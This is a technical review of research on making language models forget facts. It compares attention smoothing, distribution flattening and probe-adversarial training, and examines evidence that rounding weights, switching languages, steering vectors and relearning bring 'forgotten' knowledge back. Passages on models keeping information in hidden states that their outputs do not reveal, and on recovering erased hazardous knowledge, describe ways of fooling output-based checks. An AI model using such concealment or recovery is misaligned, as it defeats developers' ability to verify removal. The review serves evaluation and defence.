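A smoothed teacher is useful only if it loses facts sooner than it loses the ability to write. To check this, Zare Zade and colleagues had GPT-4o mark which tokens in the TOFU answers carried the requested fact and which held the sentence together, such as "is" and "the". They fed the questions and correct answers to the teacher at increasing temperatures and recorded the average negative log-likelihood, which is higher when the teacher gives the correct token a lower probability. The average rose far more steeply for the factual tokens than for the others. The same happened when they smoothed only a few early layers.

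Zare Zade and colleagues explain this by frequency. Grammatical words appear constantly in training, so a model can predict them under almost any conditions, whereas recalling a rare fact depends on attending to exactly the right place. That seems plausible and accounts for the fluency of ASU's answers, but it is weaker evidence about memory than it looks. After "Abilov was", the word "born" is easy to guess from its neighbours and "Astana" is not, so almost any damage that blurs the context would affect "Astana" more. The experiment did not compare smoothing with equally severe damage to the feed-forward layers, so it does not show whether attention has a special role in holding facts or whether facts are simply the more fragile part of the text.

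### Results on invented authors

On TOFU, Zare Zade and colleagues began with a Llama-2-7B model trained on all 200 authors and applied each method to make it forget 20 of them. They report two scores out of 100. The utility score covers the retained authors, real authors and general facts. The forgetting score combines five measures on the forget set: how much the model's wording overlaps with the correct answer, the probability it assigns to that answer, how much more probable that answer is than wrong ones, whether the model's own reply implies the correct answer, and how varied the reply's words are, which penalises gibberish. Both scores are harmonic means, so one bad component pulls the whole score down.

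| Method | Utility | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 75.9 | 3.2 |
| Gradient ascent | 54.4 | 11.2 |
| NPO | 57.0 | 70.4 |
| DPO with refusals | 0.0 | 74.4 |
| "I don't know" training | 74.2 | 61.3 |
| Maximum entropy | 73.8 | 44.3 |
| ASU-KL | 73.3 | 78.2 |

The "I don't know" row is for a version with an added term that stops the refusals from spreading to the retained authors. Maximum entropy trains the model to assign equal probability to every possible next token on forget-set text.

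The comparison with refusal training is the best evidence for ASU. The "I don't know" model hardly ever states a fact it was trained to forget, and its replies overlap with the correct answers by only 4%. Yet when the experimenters fed it the correct answers, it gave their tokens an average probability of 0.69, which shows that it still had the knowledge. ASU-KL gave them an average of 0.13. Combining ASU with refusal training produced a model that refuses and also scores 86.8 on forgetting, which Zare Zade and colleagues take as a sign that ASU removes knowledge that refusal training leaves behind.

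Maximum entropy, however, beat ASU-KL on all four components that concern knowledge. With maximum entropy, the correct answers had an average probability of 0.01 and an overlap of 4%, compared with 0.13 and 35% with ASU-KL. Its harmonic mean was lower because its replies were repetitive, with a variety score of 14 against ASU-KL's 77. Without the variety component, the harmonic mean would be about 96 for maximum entropy and 80 for ASU-KL.

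Under the retraining standard, readable replies should count towards forgetting, since a model that has never heard of Abilov still writes normal sentences. An overlap of 35% is also close to the 36% that Llama-2-7B scored before it had seen the biographies, because a wrong answer shares many words with a right one. An overlap of 4% is far below that and shows that somebody has interfered with the model. But readability is irrelevant under the information standard, and the forgetting score mixes the two standards.

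When Zare Zade and colleagues asked who was born in Astana on Abilov's birth date, both versions of ASU gave the name "Yevgeny Grinch", similar to the "Yevgeny Grimkov" that the retrained model gave in Zhai and colleagues' experiment. One gradient-ascent model repeated "full" over and over. The maximum-entropy models gave "Nikolai Abkov", which is surprisingly close to the correct name given how improbable the method had made the correct answer.

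The TOFU results also lack a baseline. TOFU supplies a retrained reference model for each forget set, as *Forget What Comes Next* (2026) notes, but Zare Zade and colleagues do not report its scores. Much of a correct answer is ordinary wording, so even a model never trained on text about Abilov would give it some probability. Without the reference scores, readers cannot tell whether 0.13 is above or below what such a model would give.

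ASU held up in harder versions of the task. When Zare Zade and colleagues removed a further 10% of the authors at each of nine steps, its average of utility and forgetting stayed near 75, while NPO and "I don't know" training deteriorated. They also had Llama-3-8B forget real people it knew from its general training. With ASU-KL, the overlap with correct answers fell from 81% to 30% and the average probability of those answers fell from 0.39 to 0.20, but the model's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, also dropped from 75.5 to 68.8.

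### News, books and hazardous knowledge

MUSE, which tests forgetting of news articles and books, provides the comparison missing from the TOFU results. The figures here are Zare Zade and colleagues' scores out of 100. In their run of NPO, the model forgot more of the books than it did in Zhai and colleagues' run.

| Model | News, verbatim | News, knowledge | Books, verbatim | Books, knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
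| Original | 57.9 | 64.4 | 99.7 | 47.1 |
| NPO | 33.0 | 56.2 | 54.4 | 36.7 |
| ASU-KL | 8.8 | 46.8 | 5.3 | 28.6 |
| Retrained without the forget set | 20.2 | 32.8 | 14.4 | 30.3 |

On the book data, ASU-KL's knowledge score ends up close to the retrained model's. On the news data, the score falls from 64.4 to 46.8, only a little over half the distance to the 32.8 expected of a model without that knowledge. Yet ASU-KL reproduces the text of the news articles less well than a model that has never seen them, so it has lost too much of their wording while keeping too much of their content.

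Reciting a long passage may be easier to disrupt than recalling a short fact. If a model gets each token right 95% of the time, it will produce a run of 40 correct tokens only 13% of the time, but a correct three-token answer 86% of the time. A small loss of accuracy at each token can therefore prevent most long quotations while leaving most short answers intact. If that is what happened here, the fall in verbatim recall is weak evidence that ASU removes facts like Abilov's birthplace.

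MUSE also measures privacy leakage, which uses the probabilities a model gives to a passage to judge whether the model was trained on it. A retrained model scores zero by definition. A negative score means that the passages still look like training data, and a positive score means that they look less familiar than they would to a retrained model. On the books, the original model scored −57.3 and ASU-KL −51.0, so by this measure almost nothing had changed. On the news, ASU-KL moved the score from −99.8 past zero to 59.6. NPO did no better on the books, at −54.6, but ASU-KL's results are still poor for a method that is supposed to erase. The books model no longer recites the text, and it answers questions about the text as a model that had never seen it would, but a statistical test of its predictions still detects familiarity with the text.

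*Forget What Comes Next* points out that the knowledge tested by WMDP, the set of multiple-choice questions about hazardous topics, comes from the model's general training and not from a short extra round of training on the forget set. Retraining a reference model without that knowledge is therefore impractical. Zephyr-7B answered 64.3% of the biology questions correctly before unlearning and 32.1% after ASU, where guessing among four options would give 25%. RMU, which deliberately scrambles hidden states, reached 31.2%. On computer security, ASU lowered accuracy from 44.8% to 31.7%, and RMU lowered it to 28.2%. Both methods preserved nearly all of the model's score on a general knowledge test.

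For WMDP, however, Zare Zade and colleagues used another version of ASU, which trains the student to match the teacher's hidden states at the seventh layer and updates only the feed-forward weights in layers five to seven. Smoothed attention supplies the training target, but the student's own attention weights do not change. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that unlearning works by weakening memorised associations *in attention*. This version of ASU also comes closest to changing the model's internal representations, because it trains the student to match hidden states and not just outputs.

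### What the theorem proves

Zare Zade and colleagues also offer a theorem, "Attention smoothing yields forgetting with fluency," which states that under certain assumptions there is a range of temperatures at which a smoothed model loses its facts and keeps its grammar. They count a factual token as forgotten when the smoothed model gives it a probability at or below a small threshold. The main assumption is that factual tokens depend on attention to a few positions, so that perfectly even attention would cut the correct token's lead over other tokens by at least some amount $m_F$. The theorem also assumes that grammatical tokens depend on a broad mixture of positions and that mild smoothing barely affects them.

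Above some temperature $\tau_F$, every factual token has lost its lead, and below some temperature $\tau_G$, every grammatical token remains about as probable as before. Any temperature between $\tau_F$ and $\tau_G$ therefore makes the model forget the facts while staying fluent. But such a temperature exists only if $\tau_F\le\tau_G$, which the assumptions don't guarantee. The proof shows that grammatical tokens stay about as probable up to *some* temperature above 1, which could be 1.01, while factual tokens might keep their lead until 3. Zare Zade and colleagues write that the condition "reflects the structure" of their assumptions, which amounts to assuming what the theorem was meant to show.

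The first step also has a gap. Suppose Astana leads every other city by at least 10 points before the final softmax, and spreading attention evenly would reduce that lead by just 1 point. The assumptions allow this because they set a minimum for the reduction but no maximum for the original lead. Astana would still lead by at least 9 points at any temperature. The proof also assumes that the output of attention goes straight to the output layer, but feed-forward layers come in between and seem to be responsible for much of recall.

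I think these gaps would matter little if the theorem's conclusion were the right one, since the experiments found temperatures that work.

The larger problem is that, even if the proof were complete, the theorem would establish only that the correct token has a low probability, which is how it defines forgetting. Its bound on that probability, $1/(1+e^{m_F/2})$, is always below one half but can be close to it. With $m_F=1$ the bound is 0.38, so a model that still gave Astana a 38% chance could count as having forgotten it. On their poster, Zare Zade and colleagues criticize other methods for this same kind of forgetting, saying that they suppress token probabilities while "leaving underlying associations intact".

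The theorem is also about the teacher, which has the same weights as the original model. Those weights still hold at $\tau=2.3$ whatever they held about Abilov before. A model can therefore satisfy this definition of forgetting without losing any information, so the theorem cannot support a claim that knowledge has been removed.

The student is a better candidate, because its weights do change. It has to match the teacher's vague predictions using sharp, ordinary attention, and perhaps the easiest way to do that is to lose the association with Astana. Checking this would require looking beyond the student's outputs, but Zare Zade and colleagues report no probe of its hidden states and no relearning test. Their poster describes ASU as "weakening associations rather than destroying representations", which they offer as the reason its text stays coherent. Taken literally, that description also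 suggests that some of what the model represented about Abilov survives.

### Weakening selected links

Other researchers have targeted attention more narrowly. Tan, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Wisdom is Knowing What not to Say*, propose attention shifting, which reduces a model's attention to the tokens that carry facts. Chen, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearning Is Not Just Erasing*, object that the same word can be sensitive in one context and harmless in another, so a method should target the route the model uses to retrieve it.

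Their method first sorts attention heads by how far back they attend on average. It uses the short-range heads to find points where the text is about to turn to something new, and the long-range heads to find earlier tokens that many later ones attend to. Small trainable additions to the attention matrices then reduce attention from the turning points to the earlier tokens that are sensitive. On Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy on the WMDP biology questions fell from 71.9% to 27.3%, close to chance, while the general knowledge score fell from 68.2% to 62.8%.

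Chen and colleagues make a more modest claim than erasure. They describe the purpose of unlearning as reducing "the accessibility of requested knowledge", and ask whether a model can forget a route to a fact. By that description, a method can succeed completely even if the fact remains in the weights.

### Flattening the answers

One can also flatten a model's answers without flattening its attention. In *Unlearning vs. Obfuscation*, Sun, Manakul and colleagues (2025) argue that many supposed unlearning methods add knowledge instead of removing it. Their example is the historian Wilhelm Wattenbach, who was born in Rantzau. Training a model on false birthplaces adds associations that compete with the true one but don't remove it, which they call obfuscation. The model may answer "Berlin" to an open question, but if a multiple-choice question leaves Berlin out, it can choose Rantzau again.

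Real unlearning, by their definition, leaves a model as uncertain as one trained without the fact:

$$H_\theta(Y\mid X,R;\mathcal{D})\approx H_\theta(Y\mid X,R;\mathcal{D}\setminus F)$$

$H_\theta$ is the entropy of the model's answer $Y$ to a question about subject $X$ and relation $R$ (such as "born in"). $\mathcal{D}$ is the training data, and $F$ is the fact. Obfuscation moves probability to a few wrong answers, so the entropy stays too low.

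DF-MCQ is short for distribution flattening with multiple-choice questions. It uses multiple-choice questions because open questions have too many possible answers to flatten directly, while a multiple-choice question has only a few option letters. A language model writes 20 passages about the person to be forgotten and turns them into 300 to 400 questions. Training then pushes the model towards giving every option the same probability, so nobody needs to mark the correct one. A second loss term preserves the model's answers about 100 other people.

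Sun and colleagues tested this on Llama-3.1-8B with ten real people, two at a time, and compared it with an obfuscation method, WHP+. WHP+ trains the model on passages about other people after replacing their names with the target's.

| Model | Refusals to open questions | Multiple-choice accuracy | Entropy over five options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0% | 74.3% | 0.18 |
| WHP+ | 9.2% | 36.7% | 1.10 |
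| DF-MCQ | 92.7% | 18.9% | 1.61 |

DF-MCQ looks exactly like guessing, which would give 20% accuracy and an entropy of 1.61. WHP+ does not, and for one pair of people the obfuscated model chose the right option more often than the original model (72% against 49%). Flattening all the answers clearly affects behaviour differently from adding a false answer.

However, some of DF-MCQ's success came from how the model was trained and tuned. Sun and colleagues trained it to be undecided on multiple-choice questions and then measured its indecision on the same kind of question. They also adjusted the learning rate until the model replied that it had no information, so the high refusal rate was partly a result of that tuning. A perfectly flat answer also isn't quite what their own definition requires, because a model that had never heard of Wilhelm Wattenbach would probably still favour a German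 town because of his name.

The yes-or-no questions are a fairer test because DF-MCQ did not train on them. When Sun and colleagues forced the model to answer, its entropy was 0.65 out of a possible 0.69, close to a coin toss. But it said "yes" to 78% of the true statements about the forgotten people and to between 58% and 66% of the false ones. Sun and colleagues attribute leanings like this to clues such as the nationality a name suggests. The difference could also be a trace of the old facts, or chance, since the test had only 23 true statements.

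Sun and colleagues see "no clear boundary between obfuscation and unlearning". They suggest that obfuscation with enough different false answers would eventually remove a fact, because dropping one association is easier for a model than memorising every possible wrong one. They expect DF-MCQ to remove the fact sooner for the same reason, since deleting it is "the easiest learning path" once the options are flat. This is a conjecture about the weights. A model could equally learn to give flat answers whenever it sees Wattenbach's name while keeping Rantzau stored in its weights. Although Sun and colleagues call their questions "probing", they examined only the model's outputs, where these two possibilities can look the same.

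## The case that current methods only hide knowledge

Suppose a model that has unlearned Nikolai Abilov's date of birth starts giving it again after a change that has nothing to do with him. The change can't have taught the model the date, so the date must have been in the weights all along. Critics of current unlearning methods base much of their case on experiments of this kind. The argument doesn't depend on a theory of where a transformer stores facts, or on how convincingly the model seemed to have forgotten the date.

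The information standard makes the argument exact. Let $Y$ be the fact, $U(\theta)$ the weights after unlearning, and $g$ any procedure that someone applies to those weights without making use of $Y$. Then

$$I\big(g(U(\theta));Y\big)\;\le\;I\big(U(\theta);Y\big)$$

The unlearned weights must have held at least as much information about the fact as the altered weights do. This follows from the data-processing inequality, a standard theorem of information theory.

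The argument depends on whether $g$ contains no information about the answer. Rounding every weight to fewer digits clearly meets that condition. Further training is harder to judge, because the training text may contain clues to the answer.

### How an output can conceal a hidden state

Reisizadeh and colleagues offer a theorem meant to show that a model's last hidden state can carry plenty of information about a secret while its output carries almost none. The output layer turns the hidden state $R$ into one score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary:

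$$V = WR + b$$

Each row of the matrix $W$ corresponds to one token, and $b$ is a list of constants. The softmax converts the logits into probabilities, which depend only on the differences between logits, so adding 10 to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged.

In a hypothetical example, the hidden state has two entries, the vocabulary consists of three cities, and $b$ is zero. The first entry is always 1. The model sets the second entry to 2 if the author was born in an even year and −2 if odd.

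| City | Weight on first entry | Weight on second entry | Logit, even year | Logit, odd year | Probability in both cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Astana | 1 | 5 | 11 | −9 | 0.67 |
| Almaty | 0 | 5 | 10 | −10 | 0.24 |
| Oslo | −1 | 5 | 9 | −11 | 0.09 |

The second entry shifts all three logits by the same amount, so the softmax cancels it. The probabilities therefore contain no information about the year, but anyone who looked at the hidden state could read it directly.

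Reisizadeh and colleagues call such a direction insensitive. Formally, a direction $v$ of length 1 is $\varepsilon$-insensitive if

$$\min_{\lambda}\max_i\big|(Wv)_i-\lambda\big|\le\varepsilon$$

so that a step along $v$ changes every logit by nearly the same amount $\lambda$. In the example, $v$ is $(0,1)$, $\lambda$ is 5 and $\varepsilon$ is 0. If the weights in the second column were 5.01, 5 and 4.99, $\varepsilon$ would be 0.01.

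The theorem describes the hidden state's position along $v$ as the sum of a part $\mu_S$, which depends on the secret $S$, and random noise with variance $\tau^2$. It then gives two bounds:

$$I(S;R)\ge\tfrac12\log\left(1+\frac{N(\mu_S)}{\tau^2}\right),\qquad I(S;Z\mid C)\le\varepsilon^2\,\text{Var}(\mu_S)$$

$Z$ is the next token, $C$ is the context the model has read, and $N$ is entropy power, a measure of spread that equals the variance when $\mu_S$ is normally distributed. For a normal $\mu_S$ with variance 4, noise with variance 1 and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the hidden state contains at least 0.80 nats of information about the secret and the output contains at most 0.0004. The output bound depends on the output layer and the hidden-state bound depends on the layers before it, so a developer could push the output bound to zero without changing the hidden-state bound.

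The formal result fits real models less well than this suggests. Entropy power is zero for a secret with finitely many possible values, such as a city or a year, so the result gives no useful bound on the hidden state for ordinary facts. But a useful bound is easy to derive for such secrets. If the secret is written as 2 or −2 and the noise has variance 1, checking only the sign gives the right answer about 97.7% of the time, which requires at least 0.84 bits of information about the secret.

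The bound on the output has a deeper problem because it holds the context fixed. In an ordinary transformer, the context determines the hidden state and therefore the next-token probabilities. Once the context is given, the output gives no further information about the secret, even if the model answers every question correctly. The proof avoids this by letting the secret and the noise vary while the context stays the same, which can't happen in a standard transformer.

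The example with three cities needs none of these assumptions and shows that hiding is possible, but not that gradient ascent or NPO actually hides facts this way. A vocabulary usually has many more tokens than a hidden state has entries, so an exactly insensitive direction is unlikely to exist by chance, and training would have to produce one or come close. Unlearning could also block a fact in earlier layers, which the theorem doesn't cover. Reisizadeh and colleagues recovered forgotten answers by training probes on hidden states, but the experiments that follow give evidence of hidden knowledge without training a probe on any answers.

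### Rounding the weights

Developers often shrink a finished model by storing its weights with fewer digits, which is called quantisation. A weight stored in 4 bits can take only 16 values. In the classic study of its effect on unlearning, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, found that rounding an unlearned model to 4 bits often brought the forgotten material back. Their simplest procedure sends each weight $w$ to the nearest multiple of a step $\Delta$:

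$$Q(w)=\Delta\cdot\text{Round}\left(\frac{w}{\Delta}\right),\qquad \Delta=\frac{\max|w|}{2^{N-1}}$$

Here $N$ is the number of bits. If the largest weight in a block is 200, the step is 25 with 4 bits and about 1.56 with 8 bits. Suppose unlearning has moved a weight from 3 to 5. Both values round to 0 with 4 bits, which erases the change, but with 8 bits they round to about 3.1 and 4.7 and remain distinct.

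Unlearning tends to make small changes to a model's weights because larger ones damage the rest of the model. The unlearning benchmarks that Zhang and colleagues surveyed used peak learning rates of 0.00001 or lower, compared with 0.0003 for the original training of Llama 3 8B. When the weights are rounded to lower precision, an unlearned model can therefore end up almost identical to a rounded copy of the original.

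Zhang and colleagues tested this on the news and book data from MUSE. For methods that also protect a retain set, they report that at full precision models kept 21% of the knowledge they were supposed to forget, and that after rounding to 4 bits they kept 83%. Rounding to 8 bits had little effect, as their explanation predicts. The table gives scores out of 100 for the books, where the models were supposed to forget the Harry Potter novels and the retain set was fan-written articles about them.

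| Model | Verbatim recall, before → after rounding | Knowledge of the books | Knowledge of the retain set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.8 → 85.3 | 59.4 → 36.8 | 66.9 → 50.5 |
| Retrained without the novels | 14.3 → 13.6 | 28.9 → 24.1 | 74.5 → 62.0 |
| Gradient ascent, with training on the retain set | 0.0 → 17.9 | 2.9 → 33.7 | 44.2 → 51.9 |
| Gradient ascent, keeping retain-set predictions stable | 13.0 → 75.6 | 15.1 → 34.6 | 33.7 → 51.3 |
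| NPO, with training on the retain set | 0.4 → 66.0 | 13.4 → 31.9 | 58.6 → 53.2 |

The retrained model, which never saw the novels, is the control. Rounding left its verbatim score almost unchanged, so rounding does not make a model better at reciting novels it has never seen. But rounding raised the NPO model's score from 0.4 to 66.0. Rounding uses only the weights, with no text or training, so the passages must still have been in the weights after unlearning. Two more complex rounding methods, which are calibrated on general text, gave similar results on the news data.

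A model trained using gradient ascent with no retain objective scored zero on the forget set before and after rounding its weights. It also scored zero on the retain set, because the training had wrecked the model.

Sadhu, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Forgetting That Sticks*, found that the average change per weight in Llama-3.1-8B after unlearning was between 47 and 828 times smaller than the narrowest gap between neighbouring 4-bit levels. Some of these changes survive rounding to 4 bits, because a weight that is already close to a boundary can cross it. But if weights lie evenly between the levels, a change 47 times smaller than the gap moves only about one weight in 47 to a different level.

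Sadhu and colleagues found much weaker recovery, however. The largest rise in accuracy on the WMDP biology questions was 5 percentage points according to their abstract and 6 to 7 according to their introduction. Many of the methods that withstood rounding had lowered accuracy by only 1.6 points on average, so there was little to recover.

Results from other recent work vary with the method. *QUAIL* (2026) reports recovery above 80% in some settings with standard methods and proposes a training loss that pushes the changes across rounding boundaries. *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) pursues the same aim by concentrating the changes instead of spreading them thinly over the network. *KUDA* (2026) reports no consistent recovery at 4 or 8 bits with its method. In *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026), rounding raised a model's score for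 knowledge of the news articles by 9.4 points to 28.8, still below the 36.0 that Zhang and colleagues' retrained model scored after rounding. Rounding lowered the score on the books.

This failure is common but not universal. Surviving it doesn't show that a fact was removed, because a change large enough to withstand rounding could just as well be a stronger block on a fact that is still in the model.

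### Forgetting in one language

Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs*, translated TOFU, a dataset about 200 invented authors, from English into Chinese, German, Russian and Turkish. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma2-9B on it in one or more of these languages, then used DPO to make the models refuse questions about two of the authors. In one example, a model that used to describe the author Abilov's influence on readers replies, "I'm not aware of that."

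A separate language model scored each answer by checking whether that answer and the correct one implied each other. Human annotators agreed with this check 89% of the time. The next table shows how much Qwen's score on the forgotten authors changed when Xiang and colleagues taught and questioned the model in one language but did the unlearning in another. The figures are averages over five choices of authors.

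| Taught and questioned in | Score before | Unlearned in English | Chinese | German | Russian | Turkish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 93 | −90 | −7 | −17 | −13 | −16 |
| Chinese | 82 | 0 | −77 | +2 | +2 | +6 |
| German | 90 | −41 | −3 | −86 | −10 | −8 |
| Russian | 95 | −10 | −6 | −11 | −90 | −3 |
| Turkish | 99 | −55 | −17 | −29 | −16 | −95 |

Forgetting transferred most readily between languages that share a script or family, and English was the most effective language to unlearn in. The model in the Turkish row scored only 11 when questioned in English, yet unlearning in English cut its Turkish score by 55 points. Xiang and colleagues suggest that questions in different languages reach a shared internal representation, even when the model can't express the answer in every language.

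One test of this idea was to tell models which language to answer in. A model taught facts in English scored 11 on questions in German, but its score rose by 61 points when it was told to reply in English. This model had not undergone any unlearning. It could recall the facts when asked in German, but failed to express them in German.

The Chinese row matters most to the dispute over hiding. After the model unlearned the facts in English, a developer who tested it only in English would find almost nothing, but it still answered questions in Chinese as well as before. Similarly, in a model taught in all five languages, unlearning in English lowered the English score from 95 to about 7 but the Chinese score only from 100 to about 92. That model may have stored the facts separately for each language, in which case the English copy could really be gone. Either way, a developer who wants to remove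 Abilov's biography, and not just its English wording, has failed.

### A vector built from other authors

Xiang and colleagues then tried to undo the unlearning without changing any weights. They made a second copy of the pre-unlearning model forget a different set of authors. They gave the pre-unlearning model and this copy the same English questions about those authors. The difference between the two models' hidden states at each layer gave a direction that represents what unlearning does in general. Finally, they subtracted these directions from the first unlearned model's hidden states at three consecutive layers as it read questions about the authors it had forgotten.

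This restored about half of the lost English performance in Qwen and about 90% in Gemma. The directions came from English questions but also brought back some of the answers in the other four languages, especially Chinese. Directions that Xiang and colleagues computed from Chinese questions worked about as well. The pattern was the same in models unlearned with gradient ascent or NPO.

As a control, Xiang and colleagues replaced the directions with random vectors of the same length. These produced smaller and less consistent gains, which they attribute to noise diluting the effect of unlearning. Disturbing the model therefore explains some but not most of the recovery.

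Although the vectors came from models that still had the forgotten facts, they couldn't have supplied the answers on their own. The same vectors served for every question, and a fixed shift can't by itself produce a date for one question and a book title for another. The different answers had to come from the unlearned model's own weights, given the question.

The recovery rates of 50% and 90% are upper limits, because Xiang and colleagues chose the intervention strength that worked best on the forgotten questions. Two or three settings can't encode dozens of answers, but choosing the best-scoring ones can inflate the result by chance. The random vectors used settings chosen for the real vectors, which slightly favors the real ones. The method also requires the model from before unlearning, so it tests what the weights contain more than what an outsider could extract.

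The experiment also particularly favours the critics. Training a model to refuse encourages it to learn a single behaviour, which one direction can then cancel everywhere. Each model had to forget information about only two authors, learned in a short round of extra training, and Xiang and colleagues warn that knowledge from general training may respond differently.

### Networks whose weights can be read

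All the experiments so far infer what the weights contain from a model's behavior. Kodama, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability*, used networks small enough that they could inspect the weights directly. Each network has two layers and takes a list of true-or-false values as input. In a typical case there are 16 values in four groups of four, and the network must output "yes" if every value in at least one group is true.

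Each group, or clause, stands in for a fact. After training, the clauses are visible in the first layer, where some neurons have large positive weights on exactly the values in the same clause. Other neurons suppress false positives.

Kodama and colleagues erased a clause in three ways, adjusting each until the network stopped recognising that clause but still recognised the others:

- Gradient ascent, as in language models.
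- Subtracting a task vector. They trained a copy of the network further on the clause, took the resulting change in the weights, and subtracted it from the original network.
- Distillation. They trained a new network, starting from random weights, to imitate the old one using only examples without the unwanted clause.

They then measured the distance between the weights that had encoded the clause and the weights in the same places after erasure. A distance of 0 means the two sets of weights point in the same direction, and 1 means they are unrelated.

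| Method | Distance, neurons that detect clauses | Distance, neurons that suppress false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.000 | 0.002 |
| Task vector | 0.004 | 0.017 |
| Distillation | 1.013 | 0.989 |

Gradient ascent and task vectors only inhibited the clause. Networks that no longer responded to it still contained its pattern, almost unchanged, and many began responding to it again even when retrained only on the other clauses. Kodama and colleagues conclude that distillation produced a different encoding.

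But the distance of about 1 is weaker evidence of erasure than it appears. A new network trained from random weights will arrange its neurons differently from the old one whatever it learns, so even a clause it recognises perfectly could score close to 1. The new network's training is better evidence that distillation removed the clause, because it didn't start from the old weights or include examples of the clause.

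Attention smoothing also trains a student to imitate a teacher, but its student starts as a copy of the original model, so the success of distillation here is not evidence that attention smoothing removes knowledge.

Kodama and colleagues show, without inferring it from behaviour, that a standard unlearning method can completely suppress a network's output while leaving the stored pattern almost unchanged. Their experiment cannot show how often unlearning merely inhibits facts in a language model, because it used two-layer networks with no attention, whose "facts" were patterns of four to eight inputs. They leave larger models to future work. Sadhu and colleagues measured tiny weight changes in Llama, which are consistent with the same thing happening there, but a small change to each of eight billion weights could still add up to a large change in what the model computes.

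### Repair and lucky guesses

Defenders of unlearning can reply that some of this recovery is of general ability, which unlearning often damages, rather than of facts. If rounding or steering repairs that damage, the model will write better sentences and make better guesses, so its score on the forget set will rise along with its other scores.

Zhang and colleagues' results lend this some support. When they rounded the model unlearned by gradient ascent with stable retain-set predictions, its knowledge of the news articles rose from 27.1 to 50.9, but its score on the news retain set also rose, from 23.1 to 45.8. A rise from a very low score can also be misleading. In the book results, gradient ascent with retain-set training pushed knowledge down to 2.9, far below what a model that had never seen the novels would score. Rounding raised it to 33.7, but the model retrained without the novels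 scored 24.1 when rounded, so most of the apparent recovery was a return to that level. On verbatim recall, the unlearned model barely recovered, reaching 17.9 compared with 13.6 for the retrained one.

The same comparison rules out repair as the whole explanation. Rounding made the NPO model much better at reciting the novels, bringing its verbatim score 73% of the way from the retrained model's score to the original's, even though its general performance, measured on the retain set, fell from 58.6 to 53.2. General skill also doesn't enable a model to reproduce long passages of a particular book word for word.

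Repairing a model can also uncover hidden knowledge. If restoring the model's general ability brings back Abilov's date of birth, the date was still in the weights, and the damage had only kept the model from using it. The reply that the model was merely repaired works only for answers that a repaired model could produce without having stored them.

Guessing is therefore the more serious worry, though how serious depends on the question. A model that recovers some fluency may well guess Abilov's birthplace, but not his birthday. If a model gave random birthdays for 20 forgotten authors, it would have about a 1 in 40,000 chance of getting the day and month right for at least three. By contrast, Sadhu and colleagues found their rise of 5 to 7 points on multiple-choice questions, where a model that has recovered slightly can rule out a bad option even if it no longer stores the answer.

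## The case that knowledge can be removed or kept out

Researchers who think removal is possible can accept that rounding a model's weights or steering the model often brings back facts it was trained to forget. They blame the methods, which mostly train a model only until its answers look right. A method that targets hidden states or weights might do better. Another option is to keep the unwanted material out of the model from the start.

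### Training against a probe

Reisizadeh and colleagues, who recovered forgotten answers by training probes on hidden states, also used such probes to improve unlearning. In their method, PARS (probe-adversarial representation suppression), a probe at each of four layers learns to write out the forget-set text from the model's hidden states. The model then learns to make even the best of these probes fail:

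$$\min_{\theta}\left[\mathcal{L}_f(\theta)+\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_r(\theta)-\frac{\beta}{n}\,\mathcal{L}_p\big(\theta,\phi^*(\theta)\big)\right],\qquad \phi^*(\theta)=\arg\min_{\phi}\mathcal{L}_p(\theta,\phi)$$

$\mathcal{L}_f$ is the NPO loss on the forget set, and $\mathcal{L}_r$ is the ordinary training loss on the retain set. $\mathcal{L}_p$ is the error of the probes, added up over $n$ layers, and $\phi^*$ is the set of probes that best read the current hidden states. Because of the minus sign, raising the probes' error lowers the objective. Suppose the best probe at every layer gives the correct next token a probability of 0.5, which is an error of 0.69. If the model changes its hidden states so that no probe can give that token a probability above 0.01, the error rises to 4.61, and with $\beta=0.5$ the objective falls by about 1.96.

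The next table gives scores out of 100 on the MUSE news articles, before and after brief relearning. SAM (sharpness-aware minimisation) is an earlier method meant to make unlearning persist after small changes to the weights. The original Llama-2-7B model scored 56.3 on verbatim recall and 63.7 on knowledge.

| Method | Verbatim, before → after relearning | Knowledge, before → after relearning |
|---|---|---|
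| NPO | 0.3 → 41.5 | 41.3 → 50.1 |
| SAM | 0.0 → 41.3 | 42.3 → 50.1 |
| PARS | 0.9 → 26.8 | 40.1 → 45.3 |

Reisizadeh and colleagues write that PARS reduced relearned verbatim recall by 61% and relearned knowledge by 19% compared with SAM, but the scores in their table work out to reductions of about 35% and 10%. That is still an improvement. With PARS, the score on the retain set fell from 55.2 to 41.7, almost exactly as it did with NPO.

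The results on TOFU are weaker. Reisizadeh and colleagues measured how often an answer implies the correct one, and PARS only lowered this score from 26.7 to 13.0, though they describe the forgetting as "perfect". Relearning raised the score to 20.4 for both PARS and NPO, which had started from 18.6, so PARS lost its whole advantage. Information also continued to leak when the researchers sampled 64 answers to each question. The leakage score fell from 84.3 to 73.7 on TOFU, and from 96.4 to 80.6 on the news.

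PARS's score on one TOFU test looks suspicious. The test measures how familiar the forget set is to the model. The original model scored −1.8, the other methods between −3.1 and −6.3, and PARS −104.6. Reisizadeh and colleagues count a lower score as better, but under the retraining standard the target is the score of a model that has never seen the biographies, which is unlikely to be anywhere near −104.6.

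PARS adds about two hours to training runs that take one or two hours with NPO, and needs 15% to 50% more graphics memory. In terms of Xu and colleagues' theory of usable information, PARS reduces the information that one family of probes can extract at four chosen layers. This goes further than output training is meant to do, but the information could survive in a form that those probes can't detect.

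### Changes that relearning does not easily undo

In *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) tried to explain why relearning works so quickly. They recorded feed-forward activations in Llama-3.1-8B on the forget set and applied principal component analysis, which finds the direction in which the activations vary most, then the direction at right angles to it that accounts for most of the remaining variation, and so on. A few dominant components accounted for most of the variation, and a long tail of minor ones accounted for the rest.

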